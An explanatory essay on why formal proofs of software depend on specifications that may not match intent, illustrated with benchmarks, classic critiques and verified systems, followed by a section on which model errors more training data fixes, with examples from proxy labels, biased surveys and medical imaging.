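This follows if they can also show that

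F ⊆ M

A proof assistant can only work with mathematical definitions. F has one, but M is whatever the people who wrote the specification had in mind. Somebody could write a formal definition of M, call it M′, and prove that F ⊆ M′. But M′ is another specification, and they would then need to know that M′ ⊆ M. Any further definition would raise the same question.

Someone has to read a specification and judge whether it matches what was meant, and a proof can't replace that step. This doesn't mean that any particular specification is wrong, or that nobody can know when one is right. Almost anyone who reads the specification for a sorting program will see that it describes sorting.

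*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *faithful* if F = M. A specification that is too weak accepts something its authors would reject, so a verifier may approve a bad program. One that is too strong rejects something they would accept, so a verifier may reject a good program. Only weakness is dangerous, because the argument depends on F ⊆ M, not M ⊆ F. A cautious author can therefore make a specification stricter than necessary, though this makes the system less useful.

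### The early critics

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, stated the core of the argument. People describe what they want informally and a program is formal, so "the transition itself must necessarily be informal." As self-described antiformalists, they had no objection to an informal step, so they did not base their case on this point.

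De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never approve a real-life program, but their main complaint was that nobody would read the proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, reusing it and finding other proofs of it, and no one would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. The prediction has since proved wrong for the microkernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, and a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that no human reads. But people still have to read the specification, so it still needs the slow, argumentative process that De Millo and colleagues admired in mathematics.

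Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Proving the software correct would probably not have helped. A proof compares a program only with its specification, and the designers would have based the specification on their model of the world, which left out the moon's reflections. Cantwell Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result of such a proof "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

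A smaller example has nothing to do with the outside world. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and writes this specification:

A × B = C

The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 still allows −1 and −14. A third attempt might require both factors to be greater than 1, but then no program can meet the specification for 13 or any other prime, unless the specification also excludes primes as inputs. A proof assistant would accept a valid proof that a program meets either of the first two versions. Cantwell Smith still thought that attempting a proof was useful, because it makes programmers spell out their assumptions, and they often notice mistakes while doing so.

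The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can reason deductively about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which has physical effects when a machine runs it. This gap between the program and the machine would remain even if the specification were perfect.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verifying a program is impossible. A specification logically equivalent to "true" accepts everything, so a one-step proof shows that any program on any hardware satisfies it. The refutation works, but only with a specification nobody would want, which rather supports the critics' other point.

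Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the more practical reply that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team still tests its verified kernel. The tests cover code that the proof assumes to be correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface to other programs is the one its designers intended. Fetzer's own position was not very far from this by 1990, when he said in an online discussion that a proved but untested system was acceptable where mistakes would be minor, as in a video game, but not in radiation therapy (Fetzer, 1990).

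### Squeezing an informal concept

De Millo and colleagues opened their paper with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition of logical correctness, meant to match a vague feeling for it, would show that the two are the same. The logician Georg Kreisel answered this challenge for almost exactly this case, in a paper that *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) dates to 1967. His answer is the best objection to the claim that no proof can connect a formal concept to an informal one.

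Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out how it works. Take an informal concept I. Find a precise concept S that is clearly sufficient for it, and a precise concept N that is clearly necessary:

1. Everything that is S is I.
2. Everything that is I is N.

I now lies somewhere between S and N. This is nothing special, since "tall man" lies between "man over seven feet" and "man over five feet". But suppose mathematicians can also prove a third statement:

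3. Everything that is N is S.

Then all three concepts cover exactly the same things, and the informal one turns out to have a precise boundary.

In Kreisel's case, I means that an argument is valid because of its form, S means that it has a proof in a standard system of logical rules, and N means that it has no counterexample among the natural numbers. For instance, "some A are B, and some A are C, so some B are C" can't be valid, because if A means numbers, B means even numbers and C means odd numbers, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The third statement follows from the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not".

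This argument gives mathematicians excellent reason to believe that a formal definition of validity matches an informal one, so critics must word their argument carefully. But the first two statements both mention I, and people accept them because they seem obvious once they understand the concept. A squeezing argument replaces one hard judgement, whether two concepts match everywhere, with two easy ones and a theorem.

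Kreisel's argument also works only after someone has refined the everyday concept of validity. Peter Smith points out that everyday ideas of validity don't settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians have to decide such cases before the argument can start, and they could reasonably decide them differently.

It is hard to see how this could help a hospital define "needs extra care". Doctors might agree that anyone with several worsening chronic illnesses needs it and that nobody in perfect health does, but most of the patients they have to decide about fall in between. No theorem will settle those cases, because who benefits from a nurse's visit depends on facts about the patients.

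### Proving that a specification is wrong

Mathematics does much better at showing that a specification fails to match what its authors meant. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It had two requirements:

- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- The result has no repeats.

Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". But an empty list satisfies both requirements for any input, so a verifier would approve a program that always returned an empty list. The corrected version also requires the result to contain every element that appears in both lists.

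It is easy to prove that the empty list passes. To conclude that the specification is wrong, we also need the premise that an empty list is the wrong answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. That premise is informal, but nobody would dispute it. A proof can therefore help refute a specification with a judgement about only one case, whereas confirming a specification would take a judgement about every case.

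Sometimes a proof can rule out a whole family of specifications. Suppose a hospital wants its patient-selection system to be fair to two groups and writes down three conditions:

- A selected patient is equally likely to need care, whichever group they belong to.
- The system finds the same share of the patients who need care in each group.
- The system wrongly selects the same share of the patients who don't need care in each group.

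Each condition sounds reasonable. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, but 400 need care in group 1 and 200 in group 2. If the first two shares are 80%, the remaining figures follow by arithmetic.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need care | 400 | 200 |
| Those the system finds (80%) | 320 | 160 |
| All selected patients (80% need care) | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly selected patients | 80 | 40 |
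| Patients who don't need care | 600 | 800 |
| Share of these wrongly selected | 13.3% | 5% |

The third condition fails, and no change to the system can rescue it while the first two hold at 80%. In general, if p is the share of a group that needs care, v the share of selected patients who need it, and t the share of needy patients whom the system finds, then

share wrongly selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

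If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must also differ, unless the system selects only people who need care or only people who don't. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a well-known version of this finding in 2017.

The theorem saves developers from searching for a system that can't exist. It would show that fairness is impossible only if fairness requires all three conditions, and it doesn't rule out meeting the first alone. Deciding which condition to give up means weighing the harm of missing a sick patient against the waste of a place on a healthy one. The calculation also takes the number of patients who need care as given. If the hospital had counted them by their medical bills, the algebra would still be valid, but the values of p would be wrong.

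### When two specifications agree

Another idea is to have two people write a specification separately and then prove the two versions equivalent. If both describe exactly the same behaviour, perhaps both are right.

How much this proves depends on how likely different authors are to make the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for 30 specifications of one small task. The program had to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such position. Only five of the specifications were correct. Eight shared one mistake, accepting −1 even when such a position exists.

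At those rates, the chance that two independent attempts both contain the shared mistake is (8/30)², or about 7%. The chance that both are correct is (5/30)², or about 3%. Two attempts that agreed would therefore be wrong at least 72% of the time.

Dai and colleagues reduce this risk by making the model write each specification in two purpose-built formal languages. Both can express the right specification, but they structure formulas differently, so the model has to work out the task again in each. Their system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The proportion of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative they tried on one set of tasks, and 42.9% higher on another. On the second set, accepted specifications that allowed all the known right answers caught 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3%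 for the best alternative.

These gains are useful, but they come from an experimental finding that language models are less likely to repeat a mistake when the notation changes. The researchers decided which specifications were correct by running them against reference answers and faulty programs, because only the user knows what the user meant.

### Errors in human-written specifications

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small problems for verified programming in Lean. For each problem, an AI system reads an English description, writes a specification, and is scored on whether it can prove that specification equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. In a separate stage, the system writes a program and proves that it satisfies the reference.

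Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the references with three AI agents and found errors in 80 of the 161. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. For another 13 problems, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference. Earlier researchers, using automated tests, had flagged only 18 entries.

The errors badly distorted the scores. In its first run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that fitted the English description, but it could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the references. The 147 is less certain than the 80 because the agent itself judged whether its specifications fitted, though the researchers inspected its work. After a second run, the researchers asked the agent to write down every reasonable reading of 105 problems that it had not matched in that run. It produced 290 candidates,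 and 15 of them matched.

Sosso and colleagues also found that the scoring rule can wrongly reward a specification that nothing can satisfy. All such specifications are logically equivalent, so a system that writes one gets credit if the reference is also impossible to satisfy.

An error rate of one half is high for exercises this small. It may not apply to specifications like seL4's, which engineers have used and corrected for years. But specialists in specification wrote CLEVER's references, and Lean accepted every file, since a definition can be well formed and still describe the wrong thing.

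### Testing a specification

Agarwal and colleagues test specifications on examples, without using references. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. An AI agent reads each problem and writes a formal specification for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs.

They illustrate the method with a search problem. A program receives a sorted list and a number k, and must return the first position at which k appears, counting from zero, or −1 if k isn't there. A faithful specification has two parts. For the input, it requires

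a₀ ≤ a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ₋₁

The specification requires the output r to be −1 if k is not in the list, and otherwise the index of the first element equal to k. Each part can be too weak or too strong, which gives four kinds of test case.

| Kind of test | Example | Right response | Faulty specification it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
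| Invalid input | List 3, 2, 3 | Reject | Checks the list's length but not its order |
| Correct output | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 24, output −1 | Accept | Allows only positions where k appears |
| Wrong output | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20, output 3 | Reject | Accepts any position where k appears |

The last fault is the most dangerous. Position 3 holds a 20, but the first 20 is at position 1. A verifier using the faulty specification would approve a program that returned 3, and users would have a machine-checked proof that the program met the wrong specification.

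A Verus specification is normally a logical statement that a computer can't run directly, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that turns such statements into runnable checks. Their test cases came from the contests' official tests and "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. To pass, a specification had to handle every case correctly.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8% of tasks. Other leading models passed between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models at most 25.5%. Models often failed to correctly specify problems that they could write a correct program for.

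The 77.8% probably overestimates how many specifications were faithful, since some errors may well have survived the tests. Success rates fell steadily as the researchers added more tests and made them more varied, and the hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed. Testing is still much better than having another language model judge the specifications, which missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

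Contest problems are unusual because hundreds of competitors have tried to beat their tests. In most projects, only the user can say what was meant, and Lahiri describes an efficient way to ask them, using a system called TiCoder. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which answer is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has specified that repeats don't count, perhaps without having thought about it before. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

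### Correct answers to the wrong question

One might expect mathematicians to have less trouble, because they state their problems precisely. In December 2025, researchers ran an AI system from Google DeepMind on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the 212 answers that the system's own checker considered possibly correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them:

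- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question that Erdős meant to ask.
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

Of the 63 technically correct answers, about four-fifths solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms, since nobody had told the system which definitions the website used. Better instructions would have prevented many of them. In other cases, the problem statement itself was wrong. Some statements had lost a condition when copied, and the website's version of problem 75 accurately copied a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated the problem. The researchers learned this only by consulting outside experts.

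Stronger systems will produce fewer flawed proofs, but the other 50 answers already had correct proofs, so better proving alone would not have helped with them. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification wouldn't have helped either. Lean would have confirmed that each argument proved its stated theorem, but an expert would still have had to compare that theorem with what Erdős meant. The slowest step was checking whether answers addressed the intended problem and whether anyone had already published them.

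The 50 can't serve as an error rate for specifications in general. Erdős wrote many of these problems briefly, for readers who knew the background, and a problem that is still open because of a slip in its wording is the kind a machine will solve first. Software has some similar weaknesses, though. The blogger egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, who blames unsafe requirements for nearly every accident involving software.

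### Bugs outside the proof

In software that people have verified, the remaining bugs tend to lie where the proofs stop. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that its compression code is correct. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a good specification for not losing data, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The developers therefore needed further theorems about the compression format.

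*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to an AI agent. The agent ran about 105 million tests with deliberately mangled inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because such libraries have a long history of them. It found two bugs outside the verified code.

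One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The developers had not written a specification for this part, so they had nothing to prove its code against.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum is too big and wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a space far too small for it. This is close to what Fetzer had in mind, because the reasoning about the program was valid but the system that ran it didn't behave as the proof assumed.

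Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and a few were in the specifications.

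If the verified code rarely fails, testers can concentrate on its assumptions and specification instead of spreading their effort over the whole system.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same disagreement appears in the debate about guaranteed safe AI, the proposal to verify an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical and social. They doubt that anyone can write a useful model of how a chatbot's answer will affect the person who reads it, or a specification that forbids exploiting that person's psychology. Some also complain that advocates cite powerful general systems to explain why guarantees matter, then switch to narrow, well-understood tasks to explain why guarantees are feasible.

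Defenders agree that no model of the world is perfect, but they say it only has to be cautious. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This reply is fair and fits the original argument, which needs F to lie inside M but not to equal it. But someone still has to find out whether the temperature can reach 50. And the more cautious a model of human behaviour becomes, the more outcomes it has to allow, until the verifier can approve almost nothing.

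The defenders' strongest examples are narrow. For machines that make DNA, they suggest that a board of biosafety experts should approve a list of sequences, and that a simple program should block all others. A proof could show that this program never lets an unlisted sequence through. The board would still have to judge whether each listed sequence is harmless, but that is far easier than defining "harm" in general. The drawback is that researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

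Defenders also want to monitor a system while it runs and switch to a backup if events contradict the world model. The guarantee depends on the world model, so monitoring still makes sense, though one critic argues that nobody with a guarantee would need it.

 

Both sides accept that a guarantee holds only relative to a specification and a model, so the logical question is largely settled. The remaining questions are empirical: how often specifications and models are wrong, and how easily people can find the errors. A convincing test would use a task with serious consequences. Developers would publish the specification and the world model in advance and pay outsiders to look for behaviour that satisfies both but that users consider harmful. They would then compare the verified system with one that had gone through ordinary testing, and record whether each failure came from the program, the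 specification or the model.

The defenders would have a strong case if the verified system failed much less often overall, even if all its remaining failures came from the specification or the model. If specification and model errors simply replaced programming errors, the critics would have a strong case instead. The results from lean-zip and CompCert favour the defenders where people can say exactly what a program is for. With a goal as loose as preventing harm, the developers would first have to get users and outsiders to agree on what counts as a failure.

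## Which errors does more data remove?

Developers often collect more data when they are disappointed with a system. This can work very well, because many errors come from having too few examples. Other errors don't depend on the number of examples, and basic algebra separates the two kinds.

### What a model learns from unlimited data

Take all the patients who look the same to a model because their recorded inputs, x, are identical. The model has to give them all one prediction, c. If training penalises squared errors, the average penalty for these patients is

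average of (Y − c)² = variance of Y + (average of Y − c)²

where Y is the proxy. The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero when c equals the average of Y. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to treat every x separately therefore learns the average proxy value for each x, written E[Y | x].

Its users want E[Y\* | x], where Y\* is the outcome they care about, in the notation of Guerdan and colleagues. For a model fₙ trained on n records,

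fₙ(x) − E[Y\* | x] = (fₙ(x) − E[Y | x]) + (E[Y | x] − E[Y\* | x])

The first bracketed term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't contain n, so more records from the same source don't change it.

The second bracket isn't always harmful. If the proxy is too low by the same amount for every patient, a hospital can still use it to rank patients correctly. If the amount differs between patients, the ranking can be wrong.

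### Two groups with equal need

Suppose patients in groups A and B need the same care, worth $10,000 a year on average. Recorded costs average $10,000 in group A but only $8,000 in group B, because group B's members find it harder to get to appointments. Within each group, costs have a standard deviation of $20,000. A model predicts a patient's recorded costs from their group alone, and its training records are split equally between the two groups. The table gives its typical results, with 95% margins of error.

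| | 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for group A | $10,000 ± $1,753 | $10,000 ± $55 |
| Estimate for group B | $8,000 ± $1,753 | $8,000 ± $55 |
| Difference between the groups | $2,000 ± $2,479 | $2,000 ± $78 |
| Typical error about group B's need | $2,191 | $2,000 |

With 1,000 records, a careful analyst would say that the groups may not differ, and their needs are in fact equal. With a million, the same analyst would be almost certain, wrongly, that group A needs about $2,000 more. The last row combines the fixed $2,000 error with the standard error, which is $894 for the smaller dataset, as √(2,000² + 894²). A thousand times as many records reduces the typical error by less than a tenth.

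The patient score predicted cost instead of need, and training it on more people's bills would not have corrected that error.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Enough data can make up for many random mistakes in labels. Suppose clerks enter the wrong yes-or-no diagnosis for a random 10% of patients. If a patient's true chance of being ill is p, the chance of being recorded as ill is 0.1 + 0.8p. True chances of 30% and 60% become 34% and 58%, so the sicker patient still ranks higher. The system just needs more records to learn that ranking than it would with correct labels.

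Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of the sick people in group A but only 60% of those in group B. A patient in group A with a 50% chance of being ill then has a 45% chance of being recorded as ill, while a patient in group B with a 70% chance of being ill has a 42% chance. Even a model trained on unlimited records would rank the group A patient above the group B patient, who is more likely to be ill.

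The same arithmetic applies to the preference data that developers use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of five raters picks it 84% of the time. But if 60% of raters prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident, adding raters makes the label wrong more often. A majority of five chooses the worse answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 chooses it about 98% of the time.

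Anglin recommends that researchers write detailed instructions for their labellers and report how often the labellers agree. One set of instructions, for classifying the questions teachers ask in class, is 74 pages long. Instructions like these may well prevent some shared mistakes. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since people who make the same mistake also agree.

### When the wrong people are in the data

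A dataset of accurate records can still give the wrong answer if some people are more likely to be in it than others. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the resulting error.

Suppose a population has N people and the dataset covers n of them, a fraction f = n/N. Let G be the quantity of interest, such as whether a person supports a candidate, and let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The average of G among the people in the dataset is E[RG]/f. Subtracting the true average gives

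error = Cov(R, G) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Quality is ρ, the correlation between being in the dataset and the value of G. Quantity depends on the fraction of the population the dataset covers, and difficulty is σ, which measures how much G varies between people. The formula needs no assumptions about how people entered the dataset.

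Meng applies it to the 2016 American presidential election. As a rough guess, all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose the voters were evenly split, but 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters answered a poll compared with 1.05% of everyone else. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point gives ρ ≈ −0.005, and

error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

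The polls would put Trump's support at 47.5% instead of 50%. The usual formula for 2.3 million responses gives a margin of error of about 0.06 points, so the pollsters would be confident in a figure that was off by about forty times that margin.

To find out how much information the responses contain, we can ask how large a random sample would have the same typical error. The standard error of a random sample of size m is 0.5/√m. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

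m = (0.5 / 0.025)² = 400

So 2.3 million responses are worth about 400 random ones. Meng estimated ρ from a large election survey by comparing people's stated voting plans with the actual results. If the difference in response rates were ten times smaller, the 2.3 million responses would still be worth only about 40,000 random ones.

Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. With ρ = 0.05, a dataset covering half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random responses.

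A larger dataset can still give the better estimate when its selection is more biased. Meng compares a survey that approaches 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those people with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The administrative dataset gives the better estimate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If it covers only 50% of the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times. A dataset that covers everybody has no selection error, because 1 − f is zero.

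But Meng's formula applies only if the recorded values can be trusted. An insurer with the medical bills of every person in the country would have f = 1 and know average spending exactly, but its figures for need could be as wrong as before.

### Three surveys of vaccination

In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers with the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

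| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of including the CDC figure. By Meng's method, its 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

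Survey researchers usually correct for underrepresented groups by giving more weight to the members they did reach. The Facebook survey didn't do this for education or race. After weighting, people with at most a high school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Census survey did weight for both, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in the same group who don't, and here they probably didn't.

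The Axios–Ipsos survey used a panel recruited by post, and gave internet access and tablets to members who had none. To test whether its weighting explained its accuracy, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Who joined the panel therefore seems to have mattered more than the weights.

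In March, the two large surveys put just under two-thirds of pairs of states in the right order, where guessing would get half. By May, this had risen to nearly nine-tenths. Image benchmarks, by comparison, often rank classifiers correctly even when the scores themselves shift. Both surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so their errors didn't cancel out when comparing one date with another either.

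Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. The CDC's count is imperfect too, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be at least 14 points too high.

### Unfairness that more records can fix

If more records can't repair a wrong label or a skewed sample, it is fair to ask what they do repair. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, studied models that make more errors for one group of people than another. They split each group's error into three parts:

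- *Noise* (N) is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make.
- *Bias* (B) is the extra error from using a type of model that can't fit the pattern.
- *Variance* (V) is the extra error from the luck of which records ended up in the training data.

The difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

More records reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Reducing noise requires new inputs. To estimate what more records would achieve, Chen and colleagues trained models on datasets of increasing size and fitted the curve

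error = αn^(−β) + δ

As n grows, the first term goes to zero and the error approaches the floor δ.

One test of this used census records of 32,561 people and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40% without reducing accuracy. According to the fitted curves, unlimited records would narrow that gap from 6 points to about 4, but would leave the gap in wrong high-income predictions at about 8 points.

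These floors are uncertain because the first term still dominates the curve at realistic dataset sizes. But Chen and colleagues found a likely source of the remaining error. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help, which would require collecting new information about each person.

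In another of their tests, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews and made larger errors for books by women. They estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. All their curves measure error against the recorded label, so a low floor doesn't mean the label is right.

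### Adding a second hospital

More data can also do harm. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect disease on chest X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them with X-rays from a second hospital added. They tested both versions on patients from the two hospitals. Because the extra data came from one of the test hospitals, it should have been about as useful as extra data can be.

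The researchers measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and reported the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this figure in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, or 43%. When they kept the total number of X-rays fixed, it fell in 51% of combinations.

Compton and colleagues blame a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not reliably linked to the disease. In one collection, 6.8% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, and in another 1.3% did. A network trained on both can lower its average error by identifying which collection an image came from. A network could tell two of the four collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the middle of the image.

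A network that uses this shortcut becomes more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other hospital, but less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell.

The image reveals the hospital, so in the algebra the hospital is effectively part of x. With unlimited X-rays from the same two hospitals, the network would learn the difference in their disease rates more precisely. This might help forecast how many patients at each hospital have pneumonia, but a doctor with a sick patient at the second hospital wants to know what is in that patient's lungs.

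The obvious remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. This worked better than using the unbalanced combined data in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat using data from the single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had originally helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

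These results depend partly on how the researchers trained and scored the networks. They deliberately kept other settings the same, and a developer who retuned each network, for instance by changing the cut-off for reporting disease, might have seen a smaller drop in performance. They also focused on performance for the worst-off group, so a network could score worse even as its average accuracy improved.

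### The case for more varied data

Those 61 improvements matter as much as the 47 failures. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, which they recognised more easily than pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a shortcut helps a network less when the disease is easy to see. A network trained on data from a hospital with few sick patients may also need more examples of the disease.

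More varied training data can remove a shortcut if the shortcut doesn't predict the right answer in the new data. Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A network trained there may learn that portable images mean disease. Adding X-rays from a second hospital that scans everyone with a portable machine would make that rule much less accurate on the training data. But if the second hospital also reserves its portable scanner for the sickest patients, adding its images will reinforce the rule. This fits the evidence from photographs, where classifiers became more robust when trained on a wider range of sources, but not when trained on more data from the same source.

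### Replacing radiologists' grades with patients' pain

A different kind of data can correct errors in the label. Doctors grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from damage inside it that the grades don't measure.

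Researchers trained a network on 25,049 X-rays labelled with the pain that patients reported, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Had they used radiologists' grades as labels, the network would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of non-Black patients on a 100-point scale. The difference shrank by 9% when researchers compared patients with the same radiologists' grade, and by 43% when they compared patients with the same score from the network.

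The radiologists' grades were also easier to get. X-rays with a radiologist's reading are in every hospital's image archive, but X-rays linked to patients' experience of pain are much harder to find, according to slides on the study from the National Academies. A developer who looked only for the largest dataset would probably have picked the wrong label.

The study also gives some of the best evidence that the variety of training data matters separately from its size. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the radiologists' grades did, and the networks trained on diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. Changing the label therefore helped even without diverse patients,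 and diversity roughly doubled the share of the difference explained.

However, a network's ability to predict pain from an image of the knee doesn't show that the pain is in the knee, as the slides argue it does. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers used X-rays from the same collection to train models that "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though neither habit is a feature of the knee. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) describes a network that identified, more than 95% of the time, which clinical centre had taken an X-ray in this collection. A network could therefore predict pain by learning which centres have patients in more pain, without detecting any damage.

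The pain study included checks for such a shortcut. Its network still predicted pain among patients of the same race and similar income and education, and the study found no sign that the network relied on features specific to one centre. These checks make a shortcut less likely, but the study couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used. The network's predictions for individuals were also weak, explaining 16% of the variation in pain compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

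Reported pain is also a proxy. It is close to ideal for a doctor who wants to know how much a patient hurts, but a surgeon also needs to know whether a new knee would help, and the study didn't test that.

### How to tell which error a system has

A developer can find out which kind of error they have with a small second dataset. They choose people at random from those the system will serve, and record both the proxy and a better measure of the intended concept for each person. For the patient score, the better measure might be a full medical assessment. They then train the system on increasing amounts of the original data and test each version against both measures in the second dataset.

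| Result as training data grows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors keep falling | Too few records | More of the same data |
| Both errors level off at a high value | Missing inputs or an inflexible model | New inputs or another type of model |
| Error against the proxy falls, but error against the better measure doesn't | Wrong label or skewed sample | A new label or better sampling |
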